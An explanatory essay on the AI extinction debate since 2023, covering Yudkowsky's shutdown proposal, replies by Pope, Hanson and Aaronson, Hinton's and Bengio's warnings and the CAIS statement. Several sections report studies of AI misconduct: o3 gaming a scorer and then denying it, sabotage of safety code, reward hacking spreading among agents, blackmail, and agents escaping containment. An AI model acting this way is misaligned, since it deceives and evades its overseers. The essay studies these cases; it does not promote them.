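Under Yudkowsky's third premise, engineers could not learn from their failures as they normally do. He also thought that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing, because nobody could calculate in advance what a more capable system would do. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, though he did not explain how he reached that figure. He thought that OpenAI's stated plan to have a future AI do the safety research should make any sensible person panic, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan.

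### Stopping it by force

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful models, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training. The cap would fall over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. Armies and governments would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

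Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes he added on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional attacks, which countries should carry out even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation. His precedent was Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. He rejected the charge that he was promoting violence, arguing that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force and that he had only been frank about it. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. A reader commenting on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing.

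Someone could support the ban without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Suppose that continuing AI development carries a 10% chance of extinction, and that a ban would cut this to 1% but add a 5% chance of nuclear war. The war would be horrific, but some people would probably survive it, so anyone whose main concern is extinction would still choose the ban. The 1% figure is doubtful, though, because the ban would have to hold for decades while the necessary hardware became cheaper and easier to hide.

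### What evolution selected for

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for his first premise is a comparison with evolution, which he had made on the podcast *Bankless* earlier that year. Natural selection favours genes that get more copies of themselves into later generations, through an animal's own offspring or its relatives'. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Selection has favoured it for billions of years, yet hardly anyone wants to maximise the number of copies of their genes. People want food, sex, company and status, which tended to spread genes in the past, and they invented contraception and used it to have sex without having children.

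Yudkowsky used ice cream as his example on the podcast. Our ancestors did better if they liked sugar, fat and salt, which they found in honey and freshly killed gazelle. Ice cream combines all three more intensely than anything in their surroundings did. Someone watching those early hunters would have had trouble predicting that their descendants would prefer ice cream.

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. They measure the error in the network's output, calculate how a slight change in each of its numbers would affect that error, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Like evolution, the process keeps whatever works and doesn't specify what the result should want. Yudkowsky's "wild guess" was that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to like things that technically counted as humans but were much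 easier to predict than real ones, in which case it would have no reason to keep us.

If the comparison with evolution holds, a training process can have one simple target and still produce a mind that wants something else, and people may not notice until that mind has new options. But evolution is a single case, and humans have so far been successful at reproducing, with a population of eight billion.

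### Pope's reply

The most detailed reply came from Quintin Pope, who, like Yudkowsky, researches alignment, the study of how to give AI the goals its makers intend. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) goes through the podcast claim by claim and puts the chance of disaster at about 5%. Pope published it in March, shortly before the TIME article.

Pope's main objection was that evolution and gradient descent change different things. He divided any learning system into three levels:

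| Level | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up how learning works | genome | training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | connections in the brain | the network's numbers, or weights |
| Applies it to the situation at hand | activity of neurons | activity in the network |

Evolution works almost entirely on the top row. Children inherit a genome that makes sweetness rewarding, but they don't inherit their parents' knowledge or opinions, and they learn most of what they value during their own lives. Gradient descent works on the middle row, which contains a model's knowledge and habits.

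On this account, the ice cream story involves two learners with different experiences. A hunter's brain rewarded him for eating gazelle, so he learned to want gazelle. A modern child's brain rewards her for eating ice cream, so she learns to want that. Yudkowsky needed an example of a single system that learned one thing in training and then pursued another. Pope's practical lesson was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this was not easy, because developers often use a reward system trained on human judgements, and they don't know exactly what it rewards.

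He also pointed out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it. A language model, in contrast, processes text about human values throughout its training.

Commenters on Pope's post pointed out a problem that his distinction does not remove. Suppose a company rewards an assistant whenever users rate its answers as helpful. Training could produce an assistant whose goal is to help people, or one whose goal is to get high ratings. As long as users can recognise a bad answer, the two behave identically and earn the same rewards, so the rewards do not favour the helpful one. They behave differently only once the assistant can fool its users. Pope's argument removes most of evolution's value as evidence about AI, but this problem does not depend on evolution.

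Pope next disputed the idea that human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so an AI's mind would probably be very strange. He replied that the size of this space doesn't matter if developers can reach only a small part of it. Few learning methods work well, and the best ones resemble the brain in learning mostly from prediction and a little from reward. Companies also train their models mostly on human writing. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 quantities, although the network had nearly 30 million. This is good evidence that similar training leads to similar ways of representing the world. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a con artist and an honest adviser may understand a client equally well but want different things.

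On the podcast, Yudkowsky had said that the hard part was getting an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect, rather than teaching it basic morality. Pope answered that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating strawberries either. In his view, developers' ability to instil a tendency is roughly proportional to the number of examples they have of it. They have almost no examples of strawberry duplication but a vast number of people being helpful or following instructions, so he expected human values to be among the easier things to teach.

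He also denied that a system trained to predict text must want to predict text, just as water runs downhill without wanting to and doesn't dig out a lake bed to get lower. But by the same reasoning, a model trained to be kind might not want to be kind, so the point doesn't favour either side.

### Whether AI safety is like computer security

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to have a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that something will find and exploit any flaw in a design. Pope thought this was the wrong habit for most alignment work. A computer defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon stops working, because attackers switch to the remaining 1%. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, Pope argued, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat it.

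Pope also argued that machine learning is unusually forgiving. Engineers can double the size of a network, swap neighbouring layers or add together the changes from separate rounds of training, and it often still works, whereas a rocket would explode if someone doubled its fuel tank at random. As an example of Yudkowsky misjudging the field, Pope cited his assumption that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, could not have worked on the first attempt. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked in less than a day. One commenter suspected that Goodfellow was unusually good at this and that other people's failures had gone unpublished.

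The 99% figure is less reassuring if Yudkowsky is right that one failure kills everyone. If companies trained 50 superhuman systems and each independently had a 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least one did would be about 39%. Pope expected that researchers could get much closer to 100% by training several models and having them check each other. That would work only if the models tended to fail in different ways.

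A commenter objected that even if training is not an adversary, the AI it produces might be. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and would call for a security mindset. So the two sides disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce a misaligned AI.

Yudkowsky's response was brief. He wrote that the post was long and asked for its strongest point, then complained that Pope had chosen an unscripted podcast for beginners over his more careful written arguments. The only objection he answered in substance was about learning. Pope had understood him to say that AI models do not improve as they train, and had called this wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone uses it, as a person does through experience. Pope added the correction but maintained that this was a design choice, since engineers can build systems that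 learn continuously, and that such systems had not leapt ahead in ability.

Pope has turned out to be right on a related question. As Pope understood the podcast, Yudkowsky doubted that models trained on text prediction with a little reinforcement learning would be reliable enough to matter much to the economy. The leading systems of 2026 descend directly from those models. But companies now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023, and models learn to cheat for reward during that stage of training.

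In April, Pope extended his case to the speed of progress with *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which disputed the idea that AI will suddenly leap ahead because humans once did. He argued that people leapt ahead when culture let each generation keep what the last had learned, and he saw no equivalent gain for AI. The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a critical *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, which Pope said had greatly misunderstood him.

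### Hanson on history and Aaronson on wisdom

The economist Robin Hanson, who had once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, disputed the premise that humanity gets only one try. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) drew on economic history and expected AI to shorten that to a few months at some point in the next few centuries. He expected the transition to last about a decade, which he argued would be plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal that systems were going wrong.

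Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky's scenario required a series of unlikely events. A single small company would have to find an innovation so powerful that its AI overtook the rest of the world combined, and keep rivals from using it in the meantime. The AI would have to be an agent with its own plans, and its goals would have to drift far from its owners' without any test detecting it. Hanson compared AI to large organisations, which are already far more capable than any individual. Their leaders take more than they should, but competition keeps the harm tolerable. He thought it was too early to do much about controlling future AI, just as nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control 20th-century weapons.

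*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone who shares Yudkowsky's view, questioned whether economic trends were relevant. It argued that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction, one would study the blast, not the usual pace of economic change. In the comments, Hanson objected that his critics kept assuming what they had to explain. He said they could not use the AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners had failed to notice and control it while it was still weak. In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued with Hanson at length about sudden takeoff. A later opponent of Hanson's, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, thought Yudkowsky had given up debating him.

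Hanson's timeline of "the next few centuries" now looks much too slow. But as he expected, no single company has pulled far ahead since 2023, and the leaders remain within months of each other. That makes a sudden takeover by one project less likely, though it also keeps up the pressure to race.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI working on safety, objected to the claim that a superhuman AI would not care about us. He began *Why am I not terrified of AI?* with what he called an emotional answer, that the demand to fear a being because it was strange and clever reminded him of school bullies. He then rejected the orthogonality thesis in its practical form. He accepted that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips was possible, but thought it would take some effort to separate great intelligence from good goals so completely. He argued that education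 has generally improved people's aims as well as their skills, and that an AI that had mastered moral philosophy to deceive us might well use it to question its own purpose.

Aaronson's historical evidence was the Second World War, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted better scientists. This is weak evidence, because Stalin's Soviet Union was on the same side and had excellent scientists too. Human students also start out with human emotions, and the dispute is over whether an AI would have anything similar. Aaronson was more persuasive when he doubted that a powerful AI must pursue a single goal. One could describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful, predicting the next word, both or neither.

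Aaronson estimated a chance of around 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He called Yudkowsky's position "Orthodox" and wrote in *Reform AI Alignment* that a large share of safety researchers now belonged to a more moderate "Reform" branch.

The day after the TIME article, Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, gave Yudkowsky credit for consistency because, unlike some signatories of the pause letter, he had never ridiculed GPT-4 as unimpressive and then called it dangerous. But Aaronson could not fill in the steps between training GPT-5 and the sudden death of his children. He could as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world, and he didn't see why the first story was a thousand times more likely. This is a fair complaint about the TIME article, which moved from superhuman intelligence to extinction in a few paragraphs. However, it is possible to predict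 an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, as when someone expects to lose to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

### The 2025 book and the charge that nothing could disprove it

Yudkowsky made the argument most fully for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published in September 2025. They wrote that the preferences of a mature AI would be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certain to conflict with ours, however its makers trained it. They thought the greatest difficulty was the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us, and "after", when it could succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker AI, but those ideas have to work the first time they are needed on the stronger one.

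The sharpest attack on the book came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, which sells AI developers simulated tasks for training their models and aims to automate human work. The shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares want would destroy Mechanize's business. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the paper's arguments carefully, though it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

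Barnett and colleagues mainly objected that no observation seemed to count against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never foresaw, and these systems rarely if ever plot to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that friendly behaviour proves little, because companies train models until they act friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody would think so without specific evidence.

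The comparison leaves out that we trust the colleague because we have known many people, who share our biology and hardly ever poison each other. We have no such experience with superhuman AI. But the complaint is right that if a theory predicts an AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win, good behaviour before then can't refute the theory and shouldn't count as support for it. The opposite forecast, that AI will remain friendly once nobody can stop it, is equally untested.

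In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT excessively flattering its users after an update. Barnett and his co-authors replied that these are recognisably human vices, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. This is a good argument against calling the drives "alien", but it is less reassuring about the danger, since a superintelligence with Hitler's aims would also be a catastrophe.

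Barnett and his colleagues also rejected the sharp line between AI that is easy to control and AI that can take over the world. Microsoft would be hard to control or switch off, but it can't easily take over the world, and they expected AI to pass through a similar middle range. During that time, developers could find and fix faults, as OpenAI had done with each new version of GPT. They also objected to the book's comparison of slowly improving AI to young dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however long they take to grow, because nobody knows anything about raising dragons.

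OpenAI's troubles in 2026 provide some evidence for each side. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company paused and added new controls, which is how improvement by trial and error should work, but its experimental models then got past some of those controls. Both failures were survivable because the models were still weak enough for the company to stop them.

### Does training produce the intended goals?

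Researchers can already study one part of the dispute, which is whether developers get the goals they train for. Yudkowsky holds that they do not, while his critics hold that they largely do. Barnett and his co-authors themselves named reward hacking, in which a model scores well by cheating, as one of the most plausible future risks.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described many cases of models cheating on tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already computed and returned that. The model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the model could see how the scoring worked in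 the research tasks. After one such cheat, the testers asked o3 ten times whether it had done what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

So the model could tell what people wanted and did something else, which counts against the hope that a model will act on our values if it understands them. But reward hacking also fits Pope's account. If a company's tests reward cheating, a model will learn to cheat, and the remedy is better tests. Yudkowsky goes further and expects the wrong goals to appear even when the rewards are right.

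Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested that stronger claim in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in training, so this is a simple case of the problem with the two assistants. The failure became rarer when the researchers varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, which supports Pope's position as long as developers know what to vary.

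A language experiment that Pope cited gives more support to the optimists. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Alex Warstadt and colleagues gave language models examples that fitted two rules equally well, one about grammar and one about something superficial, such as whether a certain word appeared. Models trained on little text before the experiment tended to pick the superficial rule, while those trained on far more increasingly preferred the grammatical one. A model trained on a lot of human writing may therefore resolve an ambiguity the way a person would. It is unclear whether this extends from grammar to goals.

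*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reported a practical success at OpenAI. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The trained models also followed some instructions in languages that hardly appeared in the feedback data. Training had given them a general tendency to do as asked, at least in tasks where people could judge the result.

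A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task can also start to misbehave on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that the sabotage was a surprise, while his critics can point out that changing a few words of instruction prevented most of the other misbehaviour.

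Sumer Vaid studied groups of agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), running 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

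People copy cheating colleagues too, so this doesn't point to alien motives, and it is far from a plan to kill anyone. But it weakens the argument from everyday good behaviour, because a company that had tested these agents one at a time would have concluded that they were honest.

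## Hinton, Bengio and the one-sentence statement on extinction

Yudkowsky had never built a leading AI system, and many researchers found him easy to ignore. In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of catastrophe too, and they were much harder to dismiss. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and led to ChatGPT.

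Hinton, 75, announced in early May that he was leaving Google. Sara Brown of the MIT Sloan School of Management reported that he left partly because of his age, but also because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Fortune (2023) quoted him telling an interviewer, "I have suddenly switched my views." He now thought that machines were very close to being more intelligent than people and would later be much more intelligent.

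### Why Hinton thought machines might learn better than brains

Hinton changed his mind while looking for ways to make computers use less energy. On a panel at CBMM, an MIT research centre that studies brains and machines, he recalled spending the spring thinking about analog computers as a way to do this. A digital program runs identically on any suitable machine, but this takes a lot of power and precisely made chips. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) describes the alternative he was exploring, in which a computer learns to use the quirks of its own hardware and needs very little power.

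Brains work in the second way. The strengths of the connections in one person's brain suit only that brain, so nobody can copy them into another. As Hinton (2023) put it in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge." A younger analog computer can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which is slow.

Digital networks can share knowledge directly. Suppose a company trains *k* identical copies of a network by gradient descent, each on different text. If *g*ᵢ is the change in the weights *w* that would increase copy *i*'s errors fastest, the company averages these changes and moves every copy the other way by a small step *η*:

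*w*(new) = *w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)/*k*

All the copies are then identical again, and each has learned from text that only the others read. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton comparing this to 10,000 people who all knew something as soon as one of them learned it. People have to share what they learn through language, which carries only a few bits per second. At ten bits per second, someone would need about 50,000 years to dictate a network's trillion 16-bit weights.

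Hinton also told the television journalist Scott Pelley, in an exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this as a sign that they had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

That last inference is doubtful. A chatbot trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may know more because it has seen more. People often need only a few examples to learn a new word or game, and in this respect they still learned better than the networks of 2023. The comparison with 10,000 people also applied only to training. As Yudkowsky had pointed out to Pope, GPT-4 did not get smarter each time someone talked to it.

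Hinton makes a good case that machines can come to know more than any person, but that does not necessarily make them dangerous. His argument for the danger relied on instrumental convergence. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), he called "get more control" a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, and said nobody knew how to prevent AI from wanting it. He also worried about misuse, and told the New York Times that it was hard to see how to stop "the bad actors".

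### Bengio's argument, step by step

Bengio had once thought that worrying about superhuman AI was like writing airline safety rules before the Wright brothers had flown. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his estimate of when superhuman AI would arrive from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. In 2026 he said that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

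Bengio set out his reasoning in May 2023, almost in the form of a proof, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He began by defining a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, so an AI that never hurts anyone can still meet the definition.

Bengio then assumed that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. Anyone who disagrees must hold that intelligence needs something supernatural or depends on the material it runs on. He also assumed that a computer that learned as well as a person would generally overtake people, because it could pool the experience of its copies, as Hinton argued, and read the whole internet. He acknowledged that evolution has given brains useful learning tricks that AI lacks. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while the computers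 that train a leading model use about a million.

His second definition was of an autonomous, goal-directed entity, which sets goals of its own and acts on them. These can be steps towards a goal that a person gave it. From this he drew three conclusions:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed. They already train weaker goal-directed systems with reinforcement learning, and the two assumptions supply the superintelligence.
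2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. If someone told it to fix climate change without saying clearly enough what counted as harm, it might design a virus to kill most of the people causing the problem.
3. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew how to build a superintelligent one, because nobody knows how to guarantee that its goals are the right ones.

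The conclusion follows from the steps, but it is modest. The second claim is almost true by definition, since a very capable agent with no guarantee of good behaviour *could* behave badly. Bengio acknowledged this and spent the rest of the essay on how that possibility might become real.

The simplest way for AI to cause human extinction would be for a person who hated humanity to instruct a superintelligent AI to destroy it. That person would not need the money and expertise that a nuclear bomb requires. Bengio had little confidence in built-in safeguards, because users had found ways around ChatGPT's within months.

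An AI could also cause a disaster through an unintended subgoal. A military system ordered to wreck an enemy's computer networks might treat the enemy population as an obstacle. A related danger is wireheading, named after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and eventually starves. An AI that found a way to control its own reward might do anything to keep the reward coming. Bengio compared this with corporations. Society wants useful products from them but rewards them for profit, so some pollute and pay the fine, or lobby to change the law.

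He expected competition to work like natural selection. Companies would copy whichever systems performed best, and those might be the ones that acted most independently and deceived people most skilfully. He also warned against building human-like machines, because we might give them a survival instinct.

Bengio proposed a ban on giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and thought the safest AI would have no goals and would only help people understand the world. He also wanted better mental health care and less inequality, so that fewer people would want to destroy humanity. He opposed a world government that watched everybody, since he expected it to act mostly to stay in power.

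Companies did the opposite of what he proposed, and by 2026 they were selling far more capable agents. That September, Bengio told diplomats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that some agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks. The behavior he described fits his account of unintended subgoals quite well, because the agents broke rules to do better at tasks people had set. It doesn't support his more extreme scenarios, such as an AI that puts its own survival above everything else.

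### Putting numbers on the argument

The essay leaves out what happens after someone builds a rogue AI. Other people would try to stop it, possibly with AI of their own. Bengio added this step in his FAQ, where he invited experts to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society does not change its rules:

- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a mid-sized company can afford.
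- *B*: if so, someone deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*))(1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*)).

Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* each have a probability of 50%, and that the defences work 90% of the time. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or just under 4%. If the defences work 99% of the time, it falls to about 0.4%, and if they work only half the time, it rises to about 19%. So two people who agree about the machines could still differ by a factor of 50 about the risk if they disagree about how well society can defend itself. Deep learning researchers have no special knowledge of that, and Bengio wrote that the exercise required expertise well beyond AI.

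The formula treats *B* and *C* as independent and assumes that the same defences work equally well against both. Bengio's main fear was that a single discovery would produce one AI far ahead of all others, leaving defenders with nothing comparable to use against it.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories wrote that it should be a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", along with other large dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence. A longer text gives people more to disagree with, as happened with the pause letter two months earlier.

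According to its short preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" that many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A privately worried researcher may say nothing for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of names removes some of that fear.

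Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by the heads of the three leading laboratories: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names Stuart Russell, Ian Goodfellow, Andrew Barto and others who wrote standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia signed too, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) also lists the singer Grimes. Neither LeCun, who worked at Meta, nor Meta's leaders signed. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

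DW also pointed out that the signatories had not said how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was or what anyone should do about it. This allowed people with very different views to sign, including Aaronson, whose estimate was around 2%. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and then partly retracted his endorsement, explaining that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not paid attention to the word "extinction".

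### What the signatures were worth as evidence

Most readers could not judge the technical arguments for themselves, so the statement relied mainly on its signatories' reputations to persuade them. It is reasonable to rely on experts, as people do when they take a prescription, but a doctor's advice rests on trials with thousands of patients, while nobody has ever observed a superintelligent AI. The signatories knew how to build the systems of 2023, which is only part of what someone would need to know to predict extinction.

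A petition also doesn't show how many people in a field agree or disagree with it. If 300 of 10,000 researchers signed, it could be that only 3% were worried and all of them signed, or that 60% were worried and one in twenty of those signed. The computer scientist Chris Manning believed that a large, quiet majority of the field did not share the fear, but confirming this would take a survey.

Hinton's and Bengio's signatures were not independent. Bengio thanked Hinton for commenting on a draft of his essay, and referred readers of his FAQ to one of Hinton's talks. If one expert persuades another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view separately. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, argued against Bengio in a public debate that June. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one group of leading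 experts must be fundamentally wrong.

The list of signatories disproved the claim that only cranks and science fiction fans worried about extinction. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures deserved more weight than the executives', because both scientists were calling their life's work dangerous and neither had an AI model to sell. This gave outsiders a good reason to look at the arguments carefully, though they could not learn from it whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

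### Four sources of catastrophe

In June Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, and his colleagues Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside supplied the explanation that the sentence had left out. Their *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* divides the dangers by cause:

- Malicious use, in which people set out to do harm. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. With an AI that was expert in biology, a similar group might be able to make something far deadlier.
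- An AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to use AI before it is safe, or to hand decisions over to it. In 2010 trading programs reacting to each other wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Automated weapons could turn an accident into a war just as quickly.
- Organisational risks, meaning accidents in complicated institutions. Researchers at OpenAI once reversed the sign of a reward by mistake while tidying up their code, and the model spent the night learning to write hateful and obscene text.
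- Rogue AI, in which the system itself pursues the wrong goal. A social media company may want satisfied users but train its software to keep them online as long as possible, and the software then learns to promote addictive or extreme material. A much more capable AI could do far more damage in pursuit of a badly chosen measure.

These causes can combine. A company in a race may skip tests, which makes both accidents and rogue AI more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face involved at least these last two, because OpenAI had chosen to test its models with some safeguards reduced.

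### The objection that dangerous people come first

Hendrycks and his colleagues blamed people for most of the risks on their list. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan drew a very different conclusion from the same observation. Their reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), appeared on the same day as the Center's statement. They accepted that AI might be making extinction more likely, but denied that preventing it should be a global priority.

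They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and do it much sooner. The greatest dangers had historically come from people who used technology to gain wealth and power, and the executives on the Center's list were in the best position to do that. Rules against future rogue AI could strengthen those executives further. The three writers were wary of people who wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

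They also argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut their data centres at once. If the danger was distant and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, then present problems such as inequality and the abuse of power were more urgent. In either case, they wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and help society cope with new ones. They also asked whether any democratic majority favoured building such powerful machines.

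The dilemma leaves out dangers that are some way off but take so long to prepare for that work has to start early. Hendrycks gave the example of pandemics, which the public had hardly thought about before COVID-19. Bengio added that governments and societies adapt slowly.

The claim about who comes first is stronger, and Bengio largely agreed with it. His own essay starts with genocidal humans. The disagreement is over what follows. In the example above, his formula gave a risk of 3.75%. If nobody ever gave an AI murderous instructions, *P*(*B*) would be zero and the risk would fall by a third, to 2.5%. Perfect alignment would make *P*(*C*) zero and reduce the risk by the same amount. But raising the reliability of society's defences from 90% to 95% would halve the risk, whether the threat came from people or machines. This is a good argument for the resilience that Lazar and his co-authors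 wanted, provided that defences built against human attackers also work against a superintelligent one.

Their worry about power is harder to reconcile with Bengio's proposals. Suppose a million people can each give orders to a superhuman AI, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of asking for a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them asks for it is about 63%. If only a thousand people have access, the chance drops to about 0.1%. Bengio therefore wanted to restrict access to any such system until its makers had shown that it was safe. But those thousand people would then control the most powerful technology in the world. He suggested that international organisations serving no single company or country should control it instead, but nobody has yet set up such an organisation.

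Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep learning team, wrote in a June letter to his readers that he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI could cause extinction at all (*Existential Risk?*, Ng 2023). He thought AI was improving health care, education and road safety, and that its real risks were things like bias, lost jobs and concentrated power. He also cited past false alarms, such as fears that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

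Past panics are a reason to distrust public fear, but they count as panics because the fears turned out to be baseless, which nobody can know in advance. Ng himself noticed that, unlike in past panics, prominent scientists shared the new fear. He promised to talk to people who believed in the risk and to keep an open mind. Like Aaronson, he was asking for a plausible path from a chatbot to extinction, which the 22-word statement did not provide.

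### Testing the objection

Swoboda and his co-authors turned a broader version of the "people, not machines" objection into a formal argument, the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here covers ignorance and carelessness as well as malice, in those who design, use or regulate AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, we can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
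3. We therefore can reduce it in this way.
4. We already have other reasons to reduce those frailties.
5. If we can reduce the risk in this way and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and his colleagues were least convinced by the argument's last step, that there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios. Society can work on both problems at once, and it may have to study those scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. For example, someone who wants to prevent careless delegation to AI needs to know what the AI might do with the power.

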